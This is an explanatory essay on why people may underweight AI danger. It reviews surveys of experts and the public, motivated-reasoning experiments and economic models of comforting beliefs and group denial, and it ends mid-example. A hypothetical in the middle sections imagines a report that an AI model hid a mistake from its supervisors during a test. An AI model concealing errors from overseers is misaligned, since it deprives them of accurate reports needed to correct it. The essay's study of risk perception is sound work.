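# Why people underweight AI danger when acknowledging it would be inconvenient: motivated reasoning and the social dynamics of risk perception

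## What it means to underweight a danger, and how it could be shown

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which a person's wish to reach a certain conclusion affects how they seek, judge or remember evidence. Several writers on artificial intelligence suspect that it helps explain why some people give so little weight to AI danger, the chance that advanced AI causes very large harm through loss of human control, misuse or accident. An engineer who came to think her product was dangerous might have to give up her income, or at least the belief that her work does good. An investor might have to sell. A person's stake in the question is what they stand to lose if the danger is real and acknowledged. If the suspicion is right, people with a larger stake will give the danger less weight than they otherwise would.

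To underweight a danger is to give it less weight in belief, attention or action than one's own evidence warrants. A person's own evidence is the only workable standard because nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe. There is no series of similar cases to count, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the possible harms, concedes that no objective figure is available. A low estimate is therefore not proof of bias. Suppose one researcher has read little on the subject and puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%, while a colleague who has spent years studying failures of AI systems puts it at 20%. Both may be reasoning well. But if the colleague is alarmed by a failure report about a rival's system and dismisses an equally bad report about her own, something has gone wrong in her reasoning, and we can know this without knowing which estimate is nearer the truth.

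People's choices about what to read complicate this definition. Someone who never opens a worrying report ends up with a belief that fits what she has read. But if she avoided the report because she feared what was in it, her fear still influenced her belief by limiting the evidence she saw. A study that tests only how people judge the evidence in front of them can miss this part of the effect.

What people believe about a danger can also differ from how much they think about it and how they act, and much of the argument about AI danger goes wrong by confusing the three. A programmer might put the risk at 10% if asked, go months without thinking about it, and tell a journalist that there is no cause for alarm. Her belief may be exactly what her evidence supports, and she may be keeping quiet to protect her job, which involves no error of reasoning. The fact that people say little about a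 danger is therefore weak evidence of what they think, and knowing what they think does not settle how they will vote or where they will work.

### Where opinion stood in 2025 and 2026

Expert estimates of the chance of AI "doom" range from near zero to near certainty. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites 99% from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, and less than 1% from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. Yoshua Bengio, another of those pioneers, gives 20%, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gives 10–25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes these last two figures. It argues for halting the race to build superintelligence, which is a reason to choose alarming numbers. The estimates are also hard to compare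 because some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean a permanent loss of human power or a disaster from which civilisation might recover.

Surveys give a less selective picture, though not a settled one. Katja Grace and colleagues, of the research group AI Impacts, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. On one version of a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, pulled up by a minority with very high estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings over several rounds, with 272 participants in late 2025. They judged that, if things go on as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. These figures aren't directly comparable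 with the 5% median, because "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and a loss of that size can fall far short of extinction.

A larger survey suggests the opposite. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers to an open question about the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs. Adding the answers about alignment and control (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) brings the total to 8.4% at most, since one answer could fall under several headings. The paper is from 2026, but the researchers answered in June and July 2024.

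O'Donovan and colleagues present their result as a corrective to the AI Impacts survey. They criticise the survey for treating researchers as if they had special access to the future, hiding their uncertainty behind probabilities, and leaving no room to describe the risks in other terms. They add that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, also objected to the survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he declined to take part after reading the questions, which he thought took the doomer's perspective for granted. If many sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high.

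This is a fair criticism of the probabilities. It is weaker evidence that researchers think extinction unlikely, because asking people what worries them most doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which she can see happening. Perhaps she distrusts her own estimate, or sees nothing she could do to prevent extinction. Or perhaps she is giving a 5% chance of everyone's death less attention than it deserves. The two surveys are consistent with each other and with all of these explanations.

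The American public is worried about AI. In a Yahoo/YouGov (2025) poll of 1,770 adults in October 2025, 53% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity at some point. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September 2026, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose harm done by people using AI and 33% chose harm done by autonomous AI agents. The Pew Research Center found that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, with nearly all of the rise coming between 2022 and 2023.

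The exact percentages do not deserve much weight. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans cannot control it, and 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% must have said yes to both, and it is hard to see how both could come true. Many respondents were probably expressing unease more than making a considered forecast. But that unease still makes it false to say that the American public is not worried about AI.

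So the claim about underweighting has to be narrower, and might concern the gap between how worried people say they are and what they do. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that shows such a gap. In it, 27% called human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues, and nearly everyone in that 27% left it off their list. The headline's "don't care" goes too far, since a voter may rank issues by what she thinks an election can change, or may have picked "likely" as loosely as some of the Yahoo/YouGov respondents seem to have done. Still, to find underweighting among the public, one would look at how much attention people give the danger.

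Or the claim might be about particular groups, especially the people who build AI. In the University College London survey, 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 official survey. Researchers employed by firms were also more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much. But AI researchers both have more to lose than the public if the technology is dangerous and know more about it, and either could explain the difference in their views.

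### Who makes the claim

In the spring of 2023, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger was already complaining in New Scientist that many of his contemporaries play down a concern Alan Turing had voiced, and he asked why more experts were not speaking up (Krueger (2023), *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?*). PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, says on its website that acknowledging the danger is frightening, so people may find it easier to dismiss the messenger. This explanation attributes the dismissal to motivated reasoning, and PauseAI has an obvious interest in its being true.

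The academic version is more cautious. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) reviewed known biases that could distort judgments about advanced AI in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, without collecting new data. They expect several of these biases to make people underestimate the danger. However, most of the biases they list don't depend on what people want to believe, and they say repeatedly that the errors can go in either direction. For example, someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may overrate the danger for the same reason that someone who has never seen a catastrophe underrates it.

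People who warn of a danger can also have something to gain, so their motives deserve suspicion as well. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology while holding a political or financial stake in it. They object to a public debate in which a few powerful voices dwell on extreme promises and extreme threats.

### Four explanations that need no wish

Honest disagreement is the most obvious alternative to motivated reasoning as an explanation. Two people can weigh the same arguments carefully and still differ because they started with different views about what AI is. In the University College London survey, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's, is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus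 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%). A researcher who doesn't expect such AI can dismiss the danger from it without any ulterior motive. That expectation may itself be wishful, but anyone who claims so needs to show it.

People may also underweight the danger because they have never heard the arguments for it, which is the explanation Field favours. He surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and asked how well they knew certain ideas from safety research. 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the thesis that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Experts who were less familiar with it tended to agree more that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23 between familiarity and agreement). Of those who knew "scalable oversight", which means methods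 for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

These associations are modest, since a correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The direction of influence is also unclear, because people who already take the danger seriously have a reason to read about it, and people with a stake in its being small have a reason not to. To test the effect of reading more directly, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts and measured opinions before and after. Three were warnings, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article on AI that didn't discuss extinction. The warnings produced no statistically significant change, though they should have changed opinions somewhat if ignorance of the arguments were the whole explanation. But only 87 participants, split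 among the four texts, got past the reading stage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and reading one brief passage is very different from knowing a literature. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed had responded.

Other errors come from the way people handle numbers. Roy-Stang and Davies cite an experiment in which participants would allocate about $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. In another, people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times running from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) over drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red (52%). A danger that could arise in many ways, each unlikely, resembles the second bet, so people will tend to underrate it. Most people also misjudge how fast a steadily compounding quantity grows. These errors could produce large-scale underweighting even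 in people who have nothing to lose by acknowledging the danger.

Selection, in which groups differ because people with different beliefs join or leave them, is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, Field's safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Working in industry may make people complacent, but selection could also produce this gap. Most of the safety researchers came from a single AI safety fellowship, which is unlikely to attract people unworried about AI, and an engineer who thinks the technology may kill everyone is less likely to take a job building it. People in industry were also the least inclined of the three groups to say that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, which fits poorly with motivated reasoning, though there were too few of them to conclude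 much from this. A public event on AI risk at Harvard University shows how strong selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event, the audience gave extinction or severe disempowerment a median probability of around 50%, ten times the median in the AI Impacts survey. Self-selection probably accounts for much of that difference, though the wording differed slightly and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys.

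### Vary the stake, hold the evidence fixed

Comparing groups is therefore not enough to show whether a stake in AI leads people to underweight its danger. YouGov found in early 2026 that 43% of Americans who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that some technology will end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. Having a stake could still lower tech workers' concern if what they know raises it by a similar amount, since they have seen different evidence from everyone else. Former tech workers may also have little left to lose, and the question was about technology in general.

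Field's reading experiment used random assignment, but it varied the evidence rather than the stakes. To test for motivated reasoning, the experimenter has to give everyone the same evidence about a danger and choose at random who stands to lose if the danger is real. This spreads people who started out sceptical or ill-informed about equally between the groups, and it stops anyone from choosing a group to suit their beliefs. Errors with numbers should also affect both groups alike. If those with something to lose still report a lower probability, the stake is the best remaining explanation. Where the experimenter can learn the truth, paying for accurate answers helps to separate what people believe from what they find it convenient to say. It would also help to give some participants something to gain if the danger is real, since motivated reasoning should raise their estimates.

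Experimenters cannot hand out careers or company shares worth millions, so the stakes in such experiments are usually small. Outside the laboratory the stakes are large, but researchers have to find a case where something unrelated to people's beliefs changed what they stood to lose, such as a rule that applied to some firms but not to similar ones. They then have to show that both groups kept seeing the same evidence.

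## How a wanted conclusion changes the weighing of evidence

In 1987 the psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the same evidence to people who had different amounts to lose if it was true. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine increases women's risk of fibrocystic disease, a breast condition, and then rated how convincing it was. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reports that women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among men, who had nothing to fear from the disease, caffeine consumption made no difference. Heavy caffeine consumers of both sexes presumably started with similar beliefs about caffeine, so if those beliefs had caused the women's doubts, the men should have shared them. The women's doubts also depended on how serious the disease seemed. *Self-Affirmation and the Processing of Health-Risk Information* (Napper,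 2005) describes a version in which Kunda told readers that the condition was common and that some doctors did not consider it a disease. Heavy and light consumers then found the article equally convincing.

Kunda could not decide at random who drank coffee, so the women who drank it may have had some reason to doubt the article other than wanting it to be false. A woman who has drunk coffee for years without falling ill, for example, has a little evidence against the article that a man lacks. But she has that evidence however serious the disease is, so it doesn't explain why her doubts should disappear when the disease sounds mild. Kunda and a colleague later reversed the threat by telling some readers that caffeine slows the progress of a serious disease. This time people who consumed little caffeine were harder to persuade, so heavy coffee drinkers are not simply more sceptical readers.

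Kunda argues that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They accept it only if they can build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. But their wish influences which memories, facts and rules of inference come to mind as they build it. Because they don't notice this, the justification feels objective to them, although they might have justified the opposite conclusion just as easily if they had wanted it.

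An experiment with a trivia game shows both the bias and its limits. Students saw a man answer a set of history questions perfectly. The experimenters randomly assigned some to expect him as a partner in the game and others to expect him as an opponent, so different prior beliefs can't account for the results. Students who expected to play against him, and so had reason to want him to be weak, rated his ability lower than those who expected to be his partner. They also thought that luck mattered more in the game and that the average student was better at it, which made his score less impressive. They still rated him above average, because they could not completely explain away a perfect score.

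If people need a justification, vague evidence should give them more freedom than clear evidence. Kunda cites research in which people were more inclined to rate themselves above average on loosely defined traits, such as sensitivity, than on traits with a plain meaning. The tendency shrank when the researchers supplied a definition. But very thin evidence can leave people unable to justify the conclusion they want. White men who expected to date a white woman, and who knew little about her beyond her tastes in food and colours, did not rate her as more likeable than did men who expected only a short meeting. Evidence about AI danger is plentiful and open to argument, so on Kunda's account it leaves a lot of room for wishes to influence both alarmed and complacent readers.

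### One reader, from question to memory

Imagine an engineer at an AI company who wants the firm's newest model to be safe. She reads a report that the model hid a mistake from its supervisors during a test.

Wanting a claim to be true may affect even the question a person asks about it. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, suggest that people ask "Can I believe this?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" of an unwelcome one. People can find some support for almost any claim and some flaw in almost any evidence, so the question they ask often determines whether they accept the claim.

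They tested the idea on 44 students at Cornell University with a well-known logic puzzle. They used a questionnaire to class each student's emotions as strongly or weakly changeable, then randomly assigned each student one of two claims to test about a group of monks and rabbis. The claim was either that every man with strongly changeable emotions had died early or that every man with weakly changeable emotions had. Four cards represented four of the men, with emotional type on one side and early or late death on the other, and the student could see only one side of each. To test the claim about strong emotions, one must turn over the "strong" and "late death" cards, because only those two can reveal an exception. Most people overlook the "late death" card. Of the students whose own type the claim linked to early death, 46% chose the right cards, compared with 10% of the others.

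The threatened students reasoned better than the rest, which makes this kind of bias hard to spot from outside. The engineer's objections to the alarming report may all be sound. Her bias would show only in her failure to look for similar flaws in a reassuring one.

If she wants more evidence, she has to decide where to look. The University of Michigan's *OK, doc—just give it to me…skewed?* reports a study in which people overwhelmingly preferred sources that deliver bad news often but imprecisely, and good news rarely but precisely, over sources that do the reverse, because imprecise bad news leaves room for hope. The engineer might similarly follow general commentary about the risks of AI but never open the detailed test results for her own product. She will also search her memory. Students whom experimenters had led to think well of introversion recalled more occasions when they had acted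 like introverts, and recalled them faster. The engineer may likewise think first of the tests her model passed.

She may also check the alarming report more strictly. In the caffeine experiment with the reversed threat, threatened readers listed fewer strengths in the research and thought less of its methods, including its sample size. They recognised that some parts of the method were stronger than others, but gave the strong parts less credit.

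Anyone weighing evidence has to stop searching at some point, and a wanted conclusion may make them stop too early. *Hot Cognition* (Thagard and Kunda, 1987) describes a computer program that simulates how this might happen. When the program reaches a wanted conclusion, it stops searching and misses contrary facts unless they were already under consideration. When a conclusion is unwanted, the program searches for counterexamples and requires more evidence, though it still accepts the conclusion if the evidence is overwhelming. A program like this can show that the mechanism would produce the bias, but not that people work the same way.

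In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave people a sham medical test, which Decision Science News describes in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. They told participants that the test was for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put saliva on a strip of ordinary paper and waited to see whether the strip changed colour, which it never did. Ditto and Lopez had told some participants that a change meant they were healthy and others that it meant they were ill, so the unchanged strip was bad news for the first group and good news for the second. According to Napper, the participants with bad news spent longer examining their strips and tried more often to test themselves again.

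Months later, the engineer may remember the report as milder than it was. Napper describes a study of how people remembered their cholesterol test results, in which those at greatest risk were the most likely to recall their results as better than they had been. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, gave participants feedback on an intelligence test and measured their beliefs about their performance either straight away or a month later. Bad feedback lowered their opinion of themselves at first, but the effect faded within the month, while the effect of good feedback lasted. Participants also recalled bad feedback less accurately than good feedback. An experimenter who questions people only just after they have read something worrying could therefore miss a bias that appears later.

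### Checking only the bad news

Unequal checking can badly distort a reader's conclusions even if she understands every source perfectly. Suppose that sources on some danger are right 80% of the time, whether or not the danger is real, and that their errors are independent. A reader who believes the first source she opens will miss a real danger 20% of the time.

Now suppose she accepts a reassuring source at once but checks an alarming one against a second, and believes in the danger only if both are alarming. If the danger is real, both will be alarming 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so she will miss it 36% of the time. A reader with the opposite wish, who accepts alarming sources at once and checks only reassuring ones, would miss a real danger 4% of the time but, if there were no danger, would believe in one 36% of the time.

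When there is no danger, the reader who checks only alarming sources raises a false alarm 4% of the time instead of 20%. If danger and safety are equally likely, she makes as many mistakes overall as she did without the extra check, and if danger is less likely than safety, she makes fewer. Someone who thinks a danger is improbable could therefore adopt this rule without wanting to dismiss it. Whether the rule is good also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing the danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the extra check is worthwhile only when the chance of danger is below about 1%.

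The reader's actual error is to treat one alarming source and one reassuring source as reassuring overall. An alarming source is four times as probable if the danger is real as if it isn't (80% against 20%), so its likelihood ratio is 4. A reassuring source is four times as probable if the danger isn't real, so its likelihood ratio is 1/4. The two cancel out, and reading both should leave her exactly as worried as she was before.

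The distortion grows if she keeps checking. Suppose she stops at the first reassuring source and accepts the danger only after five alarming ones in a row. She will miss a real danger 67% of the time, and in many of those cases she will have read two or three alarming sources before the one she believed. Stopping early would do no harm if she gave proper weight to everything she had read.

### When it is reasonable to doubt bad news

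People have good reason to doubt surprising evidence, whatever they want to be true. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a danger at 5%, then reads an alarming report from a source that is right 80% of the time. She should raise her estimate to about 17%, which means the report is still probably wrong. If she isn't sure how reliable the source is, the surprising report also gives her some reason to trust it less, but she would still be wrong to leave her estimate at 5%.

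This complicates the results of the sham medical tests. In an earlier version, participants who apparently had the deficiency rated the test as less accurate and the condition as less serious than those who apparently didn't. But Kunda points out that students tend to think they are healthier than average, and anyone who believes that about herself has grounds to question a test result that contradicts it. Some psychologists think that surprise explains the whole pattern. Napper describes work by Renner, who found that people examined unexpected results more closely and thought them less accurate even when the results were good. Edwards and Smith (1996) set out to develop a similar view, that people take an argument at face value when it fits their beliefs and scrutinise it when it doesn't.

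Scientists regard checking claims rigorously as a duty. MacCoun (1998) lists "organized skepticism" among the sociologist Robert Merton's norms of science, along with disinterestedness, which means keeping personal biases out of an inquiry. An engineer who checks only the alarming reports may not notice that she is no longer disinterested, because she can truthfully tell herself that she is being sceptical.

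An experimenter can try to separate the effect of wishes from the effect of surprise by making bad news hurt less without making it less surprising. Napper attempted this with female students who read health information about drinking. One student she quotes said of the link between alcohol and breast cancer, "I'm sceptical, but maybe it's because I don't want to believe it." In her experiments, some participants first did an exercise that focused them on their own values or strengths. In one experiment, the students who had done the exercise saw a greater risk to themselves and had stronger intentions to drink less than those who had not, and differences persisted for up to a month. The exercise provided no information about alcohol, so the effect is hard to explain unless the other students had been resisting the message partly because it threatened their good opinion of themselves.

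Three of Napper's four main studies supported this conclusion. In the other, participants who had done the exercise were less sensitive to an argument's strength. The exercise may have made them easier to persuade without helping them judge arguments better.

Older experiments also suggest that feelings are part of the cause. People who freely argue for something they don't believe often shift their opinions towards what they said. Kunda cites an experiment in which this shift disappeared when participants had taken a tranquilliser. If they were calmly inferring their opinions from their own behaviour, the drug should have made little difference.

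### Good and bad news about oneself

Economists have dealt with prior beliefs by measuring them. They ask participants what they believe, give them evidence of known reliability, and ask again. They then use Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should move a belief, to calculate the correct revision for each person.

Mobius and colleagues, in *Managing Self-Confidence*, followed 656 undergraduates who took an IQ test and then received several pieces of imperfect feedback about how they had done compared with others. According to the version published in 2022, the students gave good feedback substantially more weight than bad. They revised their beliefs too little in response to both, so the bias came mostly from giving bad news too little weight. Both the bias and the overall under-reaction were much smaller in a control experiment in which the feedback had no bearing on anyone's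 ability.

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, found something similar when participants received feedback about their own intelligence and beauty. After good news, participants followed Bayes' rule fairly closely. After bad news, they paid too little attention to the strength of the evidence, revised their beliefs less predictably, and were reluctant to learn more. When the feedback concerned something neutral, its direction made no difference.

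Later results are mixed. Some experimenters have found equally lopsided updating on matters of no personal importance, which suggests an ordinary error in handling evidence. On questions such as cancer survival and infant mortality, where everyone would prefer one answer but nobody's self-image depends on it, people have shown no tendency to trust good news more than bad. If that holds for AI, a general hope that the future will go well may bias people very little. The bias would be more likely in people whose work or self-image is at stake, such as the engineer.

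In a well-known set of experiments, Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate the chance of various bad events happening to them, told them how common each event was, and asked again. People revised their estimates more when the true rate was below their estimate than when it was above it. Shah and colleagues (2016) argue in *A Pessimistic View of Optimistic Belief Updating* that perfectly rational people could produce this pattern, so it may not be evidence of bias.

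Suppose a woman thinks that 40% of people get a certain disease, and that her own risk is half the average, or 20%. She then learns that the true rate is 30%. The experimenters count this as bad news because 30% is higher than her 20%. But it is good news for her, because the disease is rarer than she thought and she should lower her estimate to 15%. If she does, they will record her as having ignored a warning. Shah and colleagues found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments of their own once they compared people's revisions with Bayes' rule. This criticism applies less to the experiments with intelligence tests, because the experimenters knew how reliable the feedback was and could calculate what each participant should have concluded.

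### Paying people to be right

These biases can weaken when people have a reason to get the answer right. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgments, or to be evaluated, relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In some of these studies, people who learned only after seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments did no better than people who didn't have to, presumably because they had already taken in the evidence carelessly.

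Wanting to be accurate doesn't help people who lack a good method, though. Dawson and colleagues note that offering money does little to improve performance on the card puzzle, the same puzzle on which threatened students did so well. The participants in the experiments Kunda reviewed had no reason to prefer one answer to another. She suspected that when people do have a preference, making errors more serious could make their judgment worse, since they might put the extra effort into justifying what they wanted to believe. Nobody had seriously tested this when she was writing.

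The later experiments suggest that payment reduces the bias but doesn't reliably remove it. Mobius and colleagues paid students so that they earned most by reporting their true beliefs, and the students still gave good news more weight than bad. Boasting would have cost them money, so their wishes had probably shaped what they actually believed. Zimmermann found that rewards for accuracy weakened the bias in his experiments.

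When people expect to learn the truth also affects how they weigh evidence. *The Evolution and Economic Consequences of Overconfidence* describes an experiment in which participants received information about how they ranked against others. They gave good and bad news equal weight if they expected to learn their true rank soon, but favored the good news if they did not. Very few people who form an opinion about AI danger expect to learn soon whether they were right.

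## Why error about a shared danger costs the individual little

Most people who form a view about AI danger will not be harmed by their own error if they are wrong. Since the 1980s, economists have modelled how people form beliefs in such conditions. They assume that a belief guides a person's decisions and also affects how she feels. A comforting belief can lead to bad decisions, and the models predict that people will hold more comforting beliefs when those decisions would do them little harm.

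### The worker who stops being afraid

George Akerlof and William Dickens published an early model of this kind in 1982, about workers in hazardous jobs. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, describe it as having two stages. In the first, a worker chooses between a safe job and a dangerous one that pays more. She sees the risk clearly and takes the dangerous job for the money, knowing that she will probably play down the danger later. In the second, she has started the job and her fear is unpleasant. A summary by FEE, an American free-market foundation, attributes this discomfort to cognitive dissonance, which people can feel after choosing one option and giving up the others. She relieves it by coming to believe that the job is safe, so she sees no need for safety equipment when she could buy it.

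Suppose a worker has a 1% chance each year of an injury that would cost her $50,000, and that equipment costing $200 a year would prevent it. The equipment saves her $500 a year on average, so going without it costs her a net $300 a year. If freedom from fear is worth more than that to her, she is better off believing that the job is safe, even after allowing for the injuries. If it is worth less, she stays afraid and buys the equipment. Akerlof and Dickens saw this as a reason for safety laws, because workers who believe their job is safe stop protecting themselves.

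Real workers seem to notice danger when they choose a job. Viscusi, in *Job Safety*, estimates that American workers receive about $245 billion a year, in 2004 dollars, in extra pay for risking injury. But the worker in the model also sees the risk clearly at first, so a better test of the model is what people believe once they are in the job. Singleton (2024), in *Risk Perception, Dread, and the Value of Statistical Life*, compared the risks workers perceived with actual death rates. He found almost no correlation among workers who had not finished high school, which suggests that those in the more dangerous occupations underestimated their risk. The correlation was strongest among more educated workers for deaths from harmful substances, a hazard that people particularly dread. If fear were causing the denial, workers should instead be most likely to deny the hazards they dread most.

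Workers may also misjudge risks for reasons other than fear. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville and colleagues, 2005) cites studies in which construction workers underestimated the risks of their routine tasks and overestimated the risks of tasks they seldom did. Familiarity could account for both errors. Chikitani, in a University of Chicago thesis, points to selection, since people who take a risky job tend to be those who already thought it fairly safe. The process Akerlof and Dickens described could occur, but these studies give little reason to think it is the main cause of workers' misjudgments.

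### Why a little optimism is cheap

The worker in that model either buys the equipment or doesn't. Many decisions are matters of degree, and for these Brunnermeier and Parker argue that a small amount of optimism usually makes a person better off. Their argument depends on anticipatory feeling, the pleasure or dread that people feel now because of what they expect later. In the simplest case, a person makes a decision now and lives with the result later. Her well-being is

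W = ½ Ê[u(c)] + ½ E[u(c)]

where c is what she ends up with and u(c) is the satisfaction it gives her. Ê is an average that uses the probabilities she believes, and E is an average that uses the true ones. The first half of the formula is therefore how she feels while she waits, and the second half is how things turn out. Optimism raises the first half directly. It lowers the second half only by making her decisions worse.

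Suppose she is deciding how much to spend on protecting her house from floods. If her beliefs are accurate, she will keep spending until one more dollar would buy only a dollar's worth of safety. If she then becomes slightly too optimistic and spends a dollar less, she gives up about a dollar's worth of safety but keeps the dollar, so she loses almost nothing. Each further dollar she cuts would have bought more safety than the last. If her error doubles, she underspends by twice as much and loses twice as much on the average dollar, so her total loss quadruples while her extra comfort only doubles.

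Suppose a person gains $10 worth of comfort for each percentage point by which she underestimates a risk, and her worse decisions cost her $1 times the square of the number of points. Underestimating by one point gains her $10 and costs her $1. Her net gain is largest at five points, where she gains $50 and loses $25, and it falls to zero at ten. Economists call the gain first-order because it grows in proportion to the error, and the loss second-order because it grows with the square of the error. If comfort is worth g per point and the loss is k times the error squared, her net gain is largest when the error is g/(2k) points.

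If her decisions barely affect the outcome of a shared danger, k is close to zero, and nothing in the formula keeps her from believing that there is no danger at all. Brunnermeier and Parker accept that people may be unable to bend their beliefs that far, for reasons their model leaves out. They regard the bias as automatic, not consciously calculated, and suggest that people think harder and become more realistic when more depends on being right.

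### Five cents

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2007) argues that voters indulge pleasant beliefs because doing so costs them nothing, which he calls "rational irrationality". Suppose policy A would be worth $10,000 more to a voter than policy B. Voting for B by mistake costs her $10,000 only if her vote decides the result. Her expected cost is $10,000 multiplied by the chance of that, and in a large electorate the chance is close to zero. In *The Contributions of William T. Dickens*, Caplan says that Akerlof and Dickens were a major influence on the idea of rational irrationality.

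Caplan argues that people don't examine their beliefs critically until a mistake seems likely to hurt them. Someone who is sure that poverty in poor countries will get worse may have second thoughts when a friend offers to bet on it. Another of his examples is Stalin, whose government backed a quack theory of heredity that suited Marxist doctrine, although it damaged Soviet farming. Marxist philosophers also objected to relativity and quantum mechanics. But the scientific head of the Soviet atomic project warned that rejecting those theories would mean giving up the bomb, and a conference meant to start a witch hunt in physics never took place. Caplan admits that such examples don't prove his theory.

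One objection is that voters act as if their votes matter, since millions turn out and many avoid small parties for fear of wasting their vote. Caplan replies that few people would pay much to vote, and that taxes on voting used to reduce turnout substantially. Another objection is that people who lose little by being wrong also have little reason to study the question, so they may be wrong out of ignorance, without wanting any particular answer to be true.

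The same reasoning applies to physical dangers. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a man the equivalent of $5 million, and not thinking about it is worth $200 a year to him. If the danger is a fire in his house, believing in it leads him to fit alarms and replace old wiring, which might cut his risk by 0.1 percentage points a year. Denial then costs him $5,000 a year (0.001 × $5 million), far more than the $200 it is worth. If the danger is worldwide, believing in it might lead him to vote differently, write to politicians and give some money to a campaign. If these actions cut the risk by one in a hundred million a year, denial costs him five cents a year.

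With these figures, denial is worthwhile for him whenever believing in the danger would cut his risk by less than one in 25,000. The size of the danger makes no difference. Even if the chance of a worldwide catastrophe were 50%, denial would still cost him only five cents, because that is all his own actions could have saved him.

His denial harms other people much more than it harms him. If each of the world's eight billion people would also lose $5 million, his failure to act costs them about $400 million in total. So the calculation changes a great deal if he cares about them even slightly. If he gives a stranger's loss one-millionth of the weight he gives his own, he values the harm to others at $400, which is twice what denial is worth to him. But caring about others may make the danger more painful to think about.

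People with more influence over a danger don't necessarily have a stronger incentive to acknowledge it. An AI company executive who could cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would lose $5,000 by denying the danger, the same as the man with the old wiring. But if acknowledging it could cost her shares worth $10 million, her private interest still favours denial.

### When denial spreads through a group

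In these examples, one person's denial has no effect on anyone else's. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, asks when it would spread. In his model, the members of a group are working on a joint project, and each decides whether to carry on. A member's payoff at the end is

U = θ[αe + (1 − α)ē]

where e is 1 if she carries on and 0 if she stops, and ē is the share of the other members who carry on. The number α measures how much of her payoff depends on her own choice, and the rest depends on theirs. The value of the project is θ. Carrying on also costs her some effort. Everyone receives the same news about θ, and if it is bad, each member can either face it and stop, or ignore it, feel better and carry on.

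If θ is still positive after the bad news, the project is disappointing but still does some good. Colleagues who ignore the news go on doing useful work, which makes her prospects less bleak and gives her less reason to deny the news herself. If θ is negative, the project does harm, and colleagues who carry on make her future worse. Facing the facts is then more painful, so she has more reason to join them in denial, which Bénabou calls "Mutually Assured Delusion".

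Suppose the project is worth 10 if it is going well and −20 if it isn't, and everyone originally thought it had a 90% chance of going well. One-tenth of each member's payoff depends on her own choice, carrying on takes 0.5 in effort, and each point of expected future payoff adds 0.2 to how she feels now. Then bad news arrives. If a member ignores it and carries on, she wastes 0.5 in effort and loses another 2 points (a tenth of 20), so denial leaves her 2.5 worse off, whatever the others do.

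If the others face the news, they will stop, and she can expect a payoff of 0. If she persuaded herself that all is well, she would expect 10 instead, which would make her feel better now by 2. But she would lose 2.5 by doing so, so she faces the news too.

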